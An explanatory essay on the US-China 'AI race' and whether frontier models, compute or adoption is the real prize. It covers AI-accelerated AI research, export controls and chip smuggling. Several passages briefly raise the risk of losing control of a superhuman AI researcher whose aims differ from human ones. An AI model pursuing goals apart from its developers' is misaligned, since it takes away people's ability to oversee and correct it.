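# What the AI race is for: the first frontier model, the most computing power, or the widest use

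## What people mean by an AI race

The "AI race" is the common name for the competition between the United States and China over artificial intelligence. People also use it for the contest among the companies that build AI systems. The phrase is older than current chatbots. In 2020, according to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, the Armed Services Committee of the US House of Representatives recommended that the country focus on winning the race. It was unclear then whether the phrase meant a struggle for world domination or ordinary economic rivalry. In July 2025 the White House made it the theme of national policy with an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race". In November 2026, as Presidents Trump and Xi prepared to meet in Shenzhen, Liu and Widder (2026) observed in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* that Washington and Silicon Valley still respond to every major Chinese model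 by asking who is winning.

Which country leads the AI race depends on whether one counts building AI or using it. Microsoft (2026) ranked the United States first in AI infrastructure and in developing the most advanced models in the second half of 2025, but 24th in the share of working-age people who use AI. The next edition, *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), ranked it 21st in use, with 31.3 percent. The United Arab Emirates, which builds few of the leading models, came first with 70.1 percent. By the second quarter, the American share had risen to 33.0 percent but the country's rank had not changed, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (2026), in *微软报告*.

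Microsoft estimates these figures from anonymised data on software use, counting anyone aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. Somebody who asks a chatbot one question counts as much as an engineer who works with one all day. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reported that in Microsoft's count for the first half of 2025, the share of people using AI was 26.3 percent in America and 15.4 percent in China. The figures therefore do not support the shorthand that America builds AI and China uses it.

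### Invention, innovation and diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, distinguishes building a technology from using it. In an interview with The Wire China, he divided technological change into three phases. Invention is the first breakthrough, innovation is its first practical application, and diffusion is the spread of that application among users.

With electricity, getting a generator and a lamp to work was invention, and selling electric light, one of the early practical applications, was innovation. Ding points out that the largest gains in productivity came much later, when factories electrified and people connected all sorts of appliances to the supply. An observer who judged an "electricity race" by the quality of each country's lamps would have missed most of what electricity eventually did for each country's economy. The mistake would have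 been understandable, because it is hard to tell early on which applications will matter.

Ding thinks diffusion matters most for general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, are useful in most industries and lead to further inventions in them. He allows that innovation may matter more for a new medicine.

The phases can also happen in different places. Google developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), recounts how OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used that design to overtake Google. Similarly, one country can make a breakthrough, another can turn it into a product, and a third can use that product the most.

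Adoption is the decision of one person, firm or agency to use a technology, and diffusion is the sum of many adoptions. In Washington, however, "AI diffusion" often means the spread of a country's AI systems to other countries. In the podcast conversation *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), the foreign-policy specialists Christopher Chivvis and Colin Kahl mostly use the term this way, and they use "integration" for the spread of AI within the home economy. A country could do well at home and badly abroad, or the reverse, so domestic and foreign use need separate scores.

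### Frontier models and compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Models quickly lose that status as better ones appear. Graylin notes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that small models from the Chinese company Alibaba now run on an iPhone and perform about as well as frontier models from a year before. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. They often express a lead as the time a rival needs to catch up. In November 2025, for example, Kahl put the best Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones.

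Many people who talk about reaching the frontier first mean being the first to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Kahl describes AGI as AI that matches the smartest humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks, though he concedes that the term has no agreed definition. Commentators often confuse having the best model this month with being the first to build AGI, which makes a lead on this month's benchmarks sound more final than it is.

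Compute means the chips and data centres that companies use to train AI models and to run them. It does three kinds of work:

- Research consists of experiments, many of them far smaller than the finished model, that show which designs and training methods are worth scaling up.
- Training is the long calculation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds.
- Running the model, which engineers call inference, happens every time somebody uses it. The cost grows with the number of users and with the amount of work each request requires.

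Much of the same hardware can serve all three goals, so a company has to choose how to use it. Chip time spent answering customers can't be spent on experiments. A laboratory that wants to build the next frontier model first will divide its chips differently from one that wants a billion users, even if their data centres are identical. A country's total compute is therefore evidence of what it could do, but it gives little indication of which goal the country is pursuing.

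The total depends on how compute is counted. Kahl said in November 2025 that about 75 percent of the world's high-end AI compute was either in the United States or managed by big American cloud companies, against about 15 percent for China. Two months later, his Foreign Affairs essay *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) used different categories, giving American firms roughly 70 percent and Chinese firms around 10. An American company's data centre in the Gulf is American by ownership and foreign by location, and the difference matters if the worry is that a government might seize the machines or cut off their power.

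### Four candidate prizes

Most claims about who is winning refer to one of four things, though the speaker does not always say which.

| Prize | What to count | Is there a finish line? | Can two countries win at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First frontier model | Benchmark scores; months until a rival catches up | Only if people agree on a threshold, such as AGI. Otherwise the frontier keeps moving | No. Only one can be first, though the other may arrive soon after |
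| Compute stock | Share of the world's AI chips and data-centre capacity, adjusted for chip quality | No | Only one can hold the most, but both can hold enough for their purposes |
| Use at home | Share of people, firms and agencies using AI; depth of use; productivity | No. Even after everyone has AI, people can find better uses for it | Yes, unless winning means outgrowing the other |
| Use abroad | Foreign users, sales and downloads; data centres built for other countries | Only if somebody picks a market share to aim for | Not if winning means dominance. Yes if countries divide their custom |

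The race metaphor is hard to apply in the finish-line column. In the Action Plan, the White House compared the contest to the space race, which, as Arbel and Tokson remark, had an obvious end when somebody planted a flag on the Moon. But the plan also states, "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". Nobody can undo a Moon landing, but an ecosystem can shrink next year. The plan thus uses the space race to convey urgency while defining success by a lead that may not last.

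Some people think the first country to build AGI will win the race by gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate all rivals. Graylin, who doubts this, distinguishes four kinds of competition. A simple race to a benchmark has a clear end and one winner. In an arms race, rivals rely on secrecy and on denying each other resources. An innovation race goes on for many rounds and has many winners. A platform race never ends, and its outcome depends on whose systems other people build on. The last two describe the competition for use at home and for use abroad fairly well. The competition for computing power resembles an arms race when one government restricts the other's access to chips. Otherwise, it resembles an ordinary investment boom.

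Whether two countries can both win depends partly on what they want. If each wants to benefit from using AI at home, both can win, because a factory in Ohio that uses AI well takes nothing away from a factory in Guangdong. Kahl, however, describes competition between great powers as a "jockeying for relative advantage". A government that thinks this way will be unhappy with fast growth if its rival grows faster, so it will see even the use of AI at home as a contest with a winner and a loser.

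Use abroad comes closest to having an official threshold for winning. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said, "If 80 percent of the world uses the American tech stack, that's winning." (A tech stack is the set of layers a system runs on, from chips and data centres up to models and applications.) But it is hard to decide what counts as using it, since a company in Nairobi may run a Chinese model on American chips in a European data centre. Analysts often resort to counting downloads of models with open weights, whose developers release the parameters so that anyone can run and alter them. By that measure Chinese models have overtaken American ones on the sharing platform Hugging Face, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. But a downloaded model may serve a million customers or never be used, and the count leaves out most leading American models because their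 developers sell access and keep the weights. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) argues that Beijing takes use abroad more seriously than Washington does, since it recognises that the dominant AI power may not be the one with the strongest model.

### Kahl and Mitre's five races

An early attempt to break up the single race came in July 2025 from Kahl, a Stanford professor who had run policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, and Jim Mitre of the think tank RAND. They made the case in *The Real AI Race*, an article in Foreign Affairs, and summarised it in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* (2025). They count five races between the United States and China:

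1. The race to innovate, by which they mean the race to AGI. American companies have an edge, but Kahl and Mitre call it fragile. They also suspect that being first may not settle much once advanced models become easy to obtain.
2. The race to bring AI into national security organisations, for purposes such as processing intelligence, speeding up decisions and operating autonomous systems. They blame slow procurement and a resistant culture for American difficulties, and credit China's state-directed fusion of civilian and military technology with a structural advantage.
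3. The race to work AI into the whole economy while managing the disruption to jobs. Here they worry most about manufacturing. Kahl later gave a figure: in 2024 China installed about 300,000 industrial robots and the United States something like 35,000.
4. The race to build the global tech stack, which is the contest Sacks had in mind. They think American firms will follow the money to rich partner countries and leave much of Africa, Asia and Latin America to subsidised Chinese systems that are good enough.
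5. The race to the bottom, in which both sides cut corners on safety because they are in a hurry.

The list reasonably splits use at home into two races. An army can be slow to adopt AI in a country whose banks and hospitals have adopted it quickly, because different people make the decisions under different rules. Compute appears in the list as an input to innovation and as part of the stack that countries sell abroad, but not as a separate race. Unlike the other four races, the race to the bottom is one that nobody wants to win. Kahl and Mitre include it because the other races may produce it, and they recommend narrow cooperation with China, beginning with sharing information about AI incidents.

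The five races also affect one another, so scoring each separately and adding up the points would miss these effects. Chivvis pointed out that foreign sales help pay for the next generation of technology, so success abroad can also help in the race at the frontier.

In *The Myth of the AI Race*, a Foreign Affairs essay published in January 2026, Kahl revised the categories. He lists four domains: advanced models, computing infrastructure, influence over the technologies and standards that the world uses, and the integration of AI into physical systems such as robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. Compute is now a separate domain, while military and industrial uses share one, at least where they involve machines. More importantly, his conclusion changed. In 2025 Kahl and Mitre had warned that the United States might win at the frontier and lose the broader contest. Kahl now argues that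 there may be no overall winner, because an edge in one domain does not automatically carry over to the others. He expects something like an "asymmetric" bipolarity, in which American firms lead in advanced AI services while Chinese firms spread cheaper models around the world and build AI into machines. He thought the Trump administration's decision in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China made that outcome more likely.

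Liu and Widder have a more basic objection, which applies equally to one race or a list of five. They argue that officials use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the results as proof that the race is real. Their example is R1, the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek trained it on Nvidia's H800, a chip with reduced specifications that Nvidia had designed for sale to China under American export controls. A US House committee cited the chip as evidence that the controls had gaps and needed tightening, while Chinese state media cited it as evidence that the controls had failed and that China should rely on itself.

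## The case that the first frontier model decides the race

People who want to reach the frontier first usually expect whoever builds AGI first to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in the book *Superintelligence* (2014) for an advantage large enough to allow "complete world domination". A country doesn't have one just because its economy is richer or its army is better than its rivals'.

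By 2024 the idea had reached people who influence policy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and wrote that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argued that a more democratic world depended on democracies building such systems before authoritarian states did. A commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI first.

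The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, collect these statements and reconstruct the reasoning behind them, which they go on to reject. They find four assumptions:

- It is technically feasible to build AGI soon.
- Whoever controls AGI while competitors lack it has a decisive strategic advantage.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
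- Somebody else is already racing, or is likely to start.

The assumption about decisive advantage gives this race a finish line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remark that nobody speaks of a GDP race, because no level of GDP ends the contest. Without a decisive advantage, losing would also be much less frightening, since the losers could catch up.

### How a small lead could become a large one

The best American and Chinese models are currently months apart, too small a lead for world domination. Supporters of the argument expect the gap to grow through AI research feedback, a loop in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. They expect AI to take over coding and running experiments first, and later to help choose which experiments are worth running. Some economic models predict that such automation could compress many years of progress into months, according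 to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025).

The leader then has a workforce of AI systems that can do most kinds of labour. It grows and invents faster than its rivals, and turns this economic and technological superiority into military superiority.

If AI makes research 25 times faster, the leader makes as much progress in one calendar month as it used to make in 25. A rival three calendar months behind is then 75 months of ordinary progress behind, or more than six years. The same delay would put it three months of ordinary progress behind at the old speed and six at double speed.

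The 75-month figure assumes that the leader has run at full speed for all three months. If its speed rose steadily from 1 to 25 over that time, the average would be 13 and the gap 39 months. More importantly, the calendar lead is still three months. A rival that follows the same path will reach the leader's present level in three months, and if the leader's progress levels off in the meantime, the rival will close the entire gap. The leader therefore has to use its advantage within three months, unless it can stop the rival from following or the rival lacks the means to. A rival that can't speed up at all falls another 24 months of progress behind each month.

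### How much AI speeds up AI research

Direct evidence about the feedback loop was scarce until METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

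The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny reports that the figure drops to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

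Some of the scores belong to models Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared. If so, a rival government that studies only public models could badly misjudge how far behind it is.

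METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers told METR of "signs of life". METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

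Outsiders can't check most of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. The redactions cover details of bottlenecks, which matter a great deal for predicting whether the acceleration will continue.

Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious. In August it reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR calculated from the private version of the same report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning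 threshold. In an amended securities filing of November 10, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on what it expected from future models.

METR compared Anthropic with Anthropic's own past and did not measure whether it was pulling away from its rivals, which the argument for a decisive lead also requires. If every leading company doubles its speed, a six-month lead becomes equal to twelve months of progress at the old pace, but rivals are still only six months behind.

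The doubling may also have a less dramatic explanation. In a November 2026 post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist observed that OpenAI's models had shown a similar jump in pace in 2024. OpenAI had begun training models to reason through problems at length, and its scores on the index rose about twice as fast from then on. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025, so METR may have seen the same one-off improvement arriving late at a second company. METR itself thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and its 80 percent estimate applies to the current pace, so both accounts could be partly right. The redacted material probably includes the evidence that could settle the question.

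OpenAI's jump fits poorly with the racing argument in any case. The company sped up first and overtook everyone, but Anthropic later sped up too and caught it. Speeding up first did not give OpenAI a lasting lead, although AI was then doing much less of the research than it does now.

### What a doubling implies

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the doubling is a bigger deal than it sounds. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. AI progresses because companies use more compute for training and because researchers find better methods that get more out of each chip. If the two have contributed equally so far and compute keeps growing at its old pace, better methods have to arrive three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. To allow for other assumptions, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

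Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In the simple model that Cotra uses, labour and experiment compute matter equally, and the pace of discovery grows with the square root of each:

pace of discovery ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

If the company has no extra chips for experiments, doubling the pace of research requires four times the labour, and tripling it requires nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes increasingly more labour. Cotra's rough estimate for today is a tenfold speed-up of researchers' work, and Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold.

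By the same formula, a company with a fixed supply of experiment compute would need 625 times today's research labour to make discovery 25 times faster. Such an increase is less far-fetched with AI than with people, because a company can run many copies of a model, but the copies also need chips. Cotra still expects the speed-up to compound, and warns that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

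The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to turn such estimates into dates. Its members wrote *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario with one ending in which the race continues and another in which it slows down. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. By July, with more data, their preliminary figure was 75 percent.

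Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their minds after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculate that the assessment implies a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone, which puts the feedback loop five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave a less than 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

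The update is a set of forecasts, so it should not count as a second measurement of what METR found. It combines several methods:

| What Lifland and colleagues extend into the future | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| The recent trend in AI's "research taste", roughly its judgment about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| The share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
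| The speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Their own model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but they rely heavily on data from one company. If Anthropic's acceleration turns out to be a one-off, most of them will be wrong. The August model put the probability of METR's result below 4 percent. The forecasters concluded that their model was too conservative, but the low probability could also mean that the new estimate is too high.

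Several people who take the feedback loop most seriously no longer treat it as a reason to hurry. Brinsa reports that in September 2026 Amodei urged AI companies to slow down because AI was doing more and more of the work of creating its successors. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they don't think companies are on track to make a superhuman AI researcher share human aims. They add that if American companies train one soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. In that case, the winner of the research race would not have sole control.

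### Whether capability turns into dominance

Even if the feedback loop works as its believers expect, the leader still has to turn better AI into power over other countries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as numbered capability levels. Advocates of racing seem to assume that at some level AI can dominate everyone below it, even a rival one level behind. It is at least as plausible that no one-level lead is ever enough. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but be unable to do much to one at level 29.

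If they are right, the size of the lead matters more than who reaches any particular milestone first. A 75-month lead may be large enough to decide the race, but the speed-ups METR measured produce leads of six or twelve months, which may well be too small.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that rivals would let such a gap open. Followers can imitate the leader, which is often cheaper than discovery, and states can steal from it. Experts generally place AI companies at level two or three on a common five-level scale of cybersecurity, and only the top level would reliably keep out the best-resourced state attackers. A government that believes its rival is about to gain permanent dominance also has a strong motive to sabotage the rival's data centres or fire missiles at them, and that motive grows as the rival gets closer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that better security,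 perhaps with AI's help, could weaken some of these obstacles.

A fast enough feedback loop might overcome all of these obstacles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a country has a decisive advantage only if it controls the systems that provide it, and that rushing the loop makes it more likely to lose control. This is a good reason not to want to be first, but a weaker reason to think that being first would decide little, since a leader that loses control of its AI could still determine the outcome for everyone.

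They use a small payoff table to analyze a government's choice of whether to race. If both sides hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1. A side that holds back while the other races gets 0. A side that races alone gets 3, rather than the 4 that advocates of racing would give it, because the decisive advantage may never arrive. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is correct in the strict sense, but in their table racing is still never worse than holding back. It gives the same payoff against a rival that holds back and a higher one against a rival that races. Doubt about the prize therefore weakens the motive to race without removing it, and a government would still need some confidence that its rival will hold back before doing so itself.

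### How armies absorb general-purpose technologies

Military history gives a separate reason for doubt. Most theories of military innovation focus on fairly narrow technologies, such as nuclear weapons or aircraft carriers. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) look instead at general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, and call their effects on warfare "general-purpose military transformations". They argue that these effects are broad but slow to arrive, and depend on indirect gains in productivity and on a country's industrial base. For example, a factory that uses electricity to make more shells is part of the transformation, even if the shells themselves have no electrical parts.

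Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw on this work to argue that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. Military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. AI might design a much better drone in an afternoon, but someone still has to build the factory, find the materials and teach soldiers to use it. Robotics could speed up manufacturing, but its progress has been slower. Calendar time therefore matters more here than the 75 months, because a leader with a three-month head start has three months to rearm before its rival has the same designs, however far ahead its AI is.

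People who expect a decisive advantage can reply that some military uses of AI require almost no wider adoption. Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes the writer Dan Wang, who is sceptical of such an advantage, describing how a superintelligence might provide one by finding cyberattacks that cripple an enemy's command and control. A small team could launch such an attack without new factories or retrained brigades. AI might also make it easier to locate missiles and nuclear submarines, so that a country could attempt a disarming strike with weapons it already owns. And if AI led to a new weapon as potent as the atomic bomb, the slow adoption of electricity would be a poor precedent.

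This reply seems to me too strong to dismiss, but it asks a lot of the technology.

An attack on nuclear forces has to work almost completely the first time, because a single surviving submarine can retaliate, and the attacker can't rehearse against the real target. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also note that even wars involving the leading cyber powers have seen few cyberattacks with a very large impact. That record comes from before AI could do much of the work, so it is a better guide to what to expect today than to what might happen after several years of compressed progress.

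Wang questions how long a monopoly would last, since Chinese laboratories are close enough to follow and the United States could not keep the atomic bomb to itself. In the Lowy Institute article, Sam Roggeveen replies that the comparison with the bomb depends on the period. The Second World War would have gone very differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first, but it is less clear that coming second, or even fourth, mattered so much in the Cold War. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use those four years to subdue the Soviet Union. For a few months' monopoly on superintelligence to decide the race, the government that held it would have to be willing to subdue its rivals, as Washington was not, and to do it much faster.

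## The case that computing power is the prize

Someone who doubts that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others can still believe that computing power decides the race. Every use of AI needs chips, so the country with the most chips ought to get the most out of AI, even if another country has the best model.

People make this case in two ways and often merge them. The concentration argument is about how much compute one project can gather to build the next frontier model. The total-compute argument is about all the chips in a country, because they limit how much work AI can do there. A Chinese model that caught up with the best American one would be a serious loss for Washington under the concentration argument but a minor event under the total-compute argument.

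### Compute in one project

The AI Futures Project made the concentration argument in 2025, after readers complained that its scenario *AI 2027* underrated China. Its *Why America Wins* estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15 percent and everyone else 10 percent. The forecasters expected these shares to last through 2027. Yet their scenario keeps China only three to six months behind through 2028, surprisingly close for a country with a fifth as many chips.

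Their explanation is that neither country uses its chips as one block. Google, probably the American company with the most compute, had about 15 percent of the world's supply, OpenAI had 5 to 10 percent, and DeepSeek had barely 1 percent. In the scenario, China starts pooling its chips in 2026 until a single national project has 10 percent of the world's compute, which is two-thirds of everything China owns. American chips stay divided among companies, and the leading one has 15 to 20 percent. The United States therefore has five times as much compute as China, but its leading company has only 1.5 to 2 times as much as the Chinese project.

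The forecasters call these assumptions conservative, and the evidence so far suggests they were. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). If Lin is right, the gap between the laboratories was wider than the gap between the countries, whereas pooling would make it narrower.

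Lin's figure is also hard to reconcile with the concentration argument. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that China's best models were several months or more behind the leading models. If the compute in one project largely determined a model's quality, a laboratory with a tenth or a hundredth of the compute should be much further behind. Followers probably need less compute because they can imitate the leader.

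The AI Futures Project thinks talent could not make up for a shortage of chips. In its model, a research workforce 1,000 times larger makes progress only 25 times faster, because researchers run out of compute for testing their ideas. This is close to the 32 times that Cotra's square-root formula would give. The forecasters conclude that a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times would make little difference. But under Cotra's formula, four times the researchers would fully offset a fourfold shortage of experiment compute. The forecasters' conclusion is more likely to hold once AI does most of the research than while people still do. They also doubt that China has such an advantage, since American laboratories recruit from the whole world.

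### How many AI workers a country can run

Lennart Heim argued in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that total computing power matters most. He expected Chinese models to match American ones that year but thought that would matter little.

Heim likens AI systems to virtual employees. Each one needs compute, so a country's total compute limits how many it can run. A country with ten times the compute can put ten times as many to work on designing drugs, planning deliveries or improving AI itself. Heim expects the resulting growth to compound.

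Heim also explains why a country with few chips can still build an excellent model. A manufacturer with few production lines can make one flagship product, but it can't make many products, make them cheaply, or experiment much with new ones. Even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models. China can find enough chips for a few important training runs and still be short of them for everything else.

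The size of the American lead in computing power is uncertain. Heim puts it at "roughly 10 times" China's capacity, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses the same ratio. But the chart in Heim's article shows the United States with 77 percent of total capacity and China with 12 percent, a ratio of about 6.4.

Owning chips is also not the same as getting useful work from them. A simple way to put the two together is:

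useful AI work = compute × share of it in productive use × work done per unit of compute

Suppose both countries get the same work out of each unit of compute. If China uses all of its 12 percent productively, the United States can match it by using about 16 percent of its own compute productively (12/77). At 50 percent, the United States would do more than three times as much AI work as China could at its maximum. If it used only 10 percent, it would fall behind if China used about two-thirds of its compute productively.

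Compute and adoption therefore multiply each other, so it makes little sense to argue about which is the real prize. The American lead in compute is wide enough that the United States could use its chips much less well than its rivals and still stay ahead. Surveys of AI use can't show how much of that margin is left, because they count people and firms, not chip time.

However, the formula measures the amount of work, not its value. A sensible country gives its first million AI workers the most valuable jobs, so the next million add less. Many of them will also have to wait for something compute doesn't supply, such as a clinical trial or a building permit. An economy with 6.4 times the AI workers would probably get less than 6.4 times the benefit.

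### The count in late 2026

The research group Epoch AI now estimates each country's share of AI computing power from customs records, which is possible because manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 percent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American lead is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reported an American share of 78 percent for the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but they are weaker on average.

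If the United States has 72 percent of the world's compute and China has 10 percent, the United States could match all of China's compute with 14 percent of its own. The new shares also change the concentration argument. If China pooled two-thirds of its compute, an American company with 15 to 20 percent of the world's total would have 2.2 to 3 times as much as that pool.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count China's chips by where they came from. It measures them in H100-equivalents, a unit based on the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100 chip, which began shipping in 2022.

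| Where China's compute comes from | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 |
| Imported legally | 460,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million (90 percent range: 1.8 to 4.8 million) |

ChinaTalk's total for China is about 14 percent of the 20 million it takes as the world's supply. Without the rented chips, the share is 9 percent, close to Epoch's figure. Much of the disagreement about China's share may therefore depend on whether a chip in Malaysia rented to a Chinese customer counts as Chinese. A colleague reached nearly the same total by working backwards from the compute that China's models need. Even so, ChinaTalk considers its estimate accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

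Smuggling is one of the main uncertainties. Epoch AI later estimated that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, about a third of China's compute, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Some of the chips may have travelled through Malaysia. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. In December 2026, Nanos, Patel and Sherman wrote in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. That is nearly nine times the power of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which has about 81,000 H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

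China is much further behind in producing AI chips than in its existing stock of computing power. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. In H100-equivalents, that is 880,000 against 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much computing power. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* gives a forecast that looks better for China, with 2.12 million chips from all Chinese makers and about 13 percent of the world market, but it counts chips rather than computing power.

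The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip's processor. Huawei has used stockpiled and smuggled memory from South Korea, and processors made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Much of the compute that ChinaTalk lists as Chinese-made therefore relies on foreign parts. Epoch expects Huawei to use up its stockpile in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

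Chip production matters more than the existing stock because the stock is so new. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. At that rate, roughly half of the world's AI compute is less than nine months old, and a country's share of this year's chips soon becomes its share of the total. China would struggle to keep 10 percent of that total without foreign supplies.

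### Electricity

China has a clearer advantage in electricity. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* notes that China consumes about twice as much electricity as the United States and can plan new supply centrally. American data centres still used more than Chinese ones in 2024, at 184 to 231 terawatt-hours against 140. That is at most 1.7 times as much, a far smaller lead than the American lead in AI compute, partly because data centres also do a lot of ordinary computing.

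In June 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026) called the American lead fragile because grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition were all becoming tighter constraints. The biggest American technology companies planned to spend about $670 billion on compute that year, but data centres are of little use without a grid connection.

For now, though, chips seem to be scarcer than power. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, concluded in May that chip production was now limiting the build-out. A country with spare electricity can make up for inefficient chips by running more of them, but only if it can get enough chips. The AI Futures Project likewise expects American companies to find enough power through 2028. It concedes that China would be in a strong position if the decisive period came in the 2030s, when American power shortages could be worse and China may be making good chips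 of its own. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share of AI compute, measured in gigawatts, will rise from around 11 percent to about 15 percent by 2031.

### What export controls do

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but the controls explain only part of the gap in computing power. The AI Futures Project estimated that they made compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies, which were also spending about a quarter as much on chips as American ones. Multiplying the two gives a gap of 6.4 to one, most of it due to the difference in spending. The controls may have caused some of that difference, since companies can't spend money on chips that nobody will sell them. But Chinese companies also have less capital. Chan contrasted Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion over three years with the roughly $80 billion Microsoft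 spent in 2025 alone.

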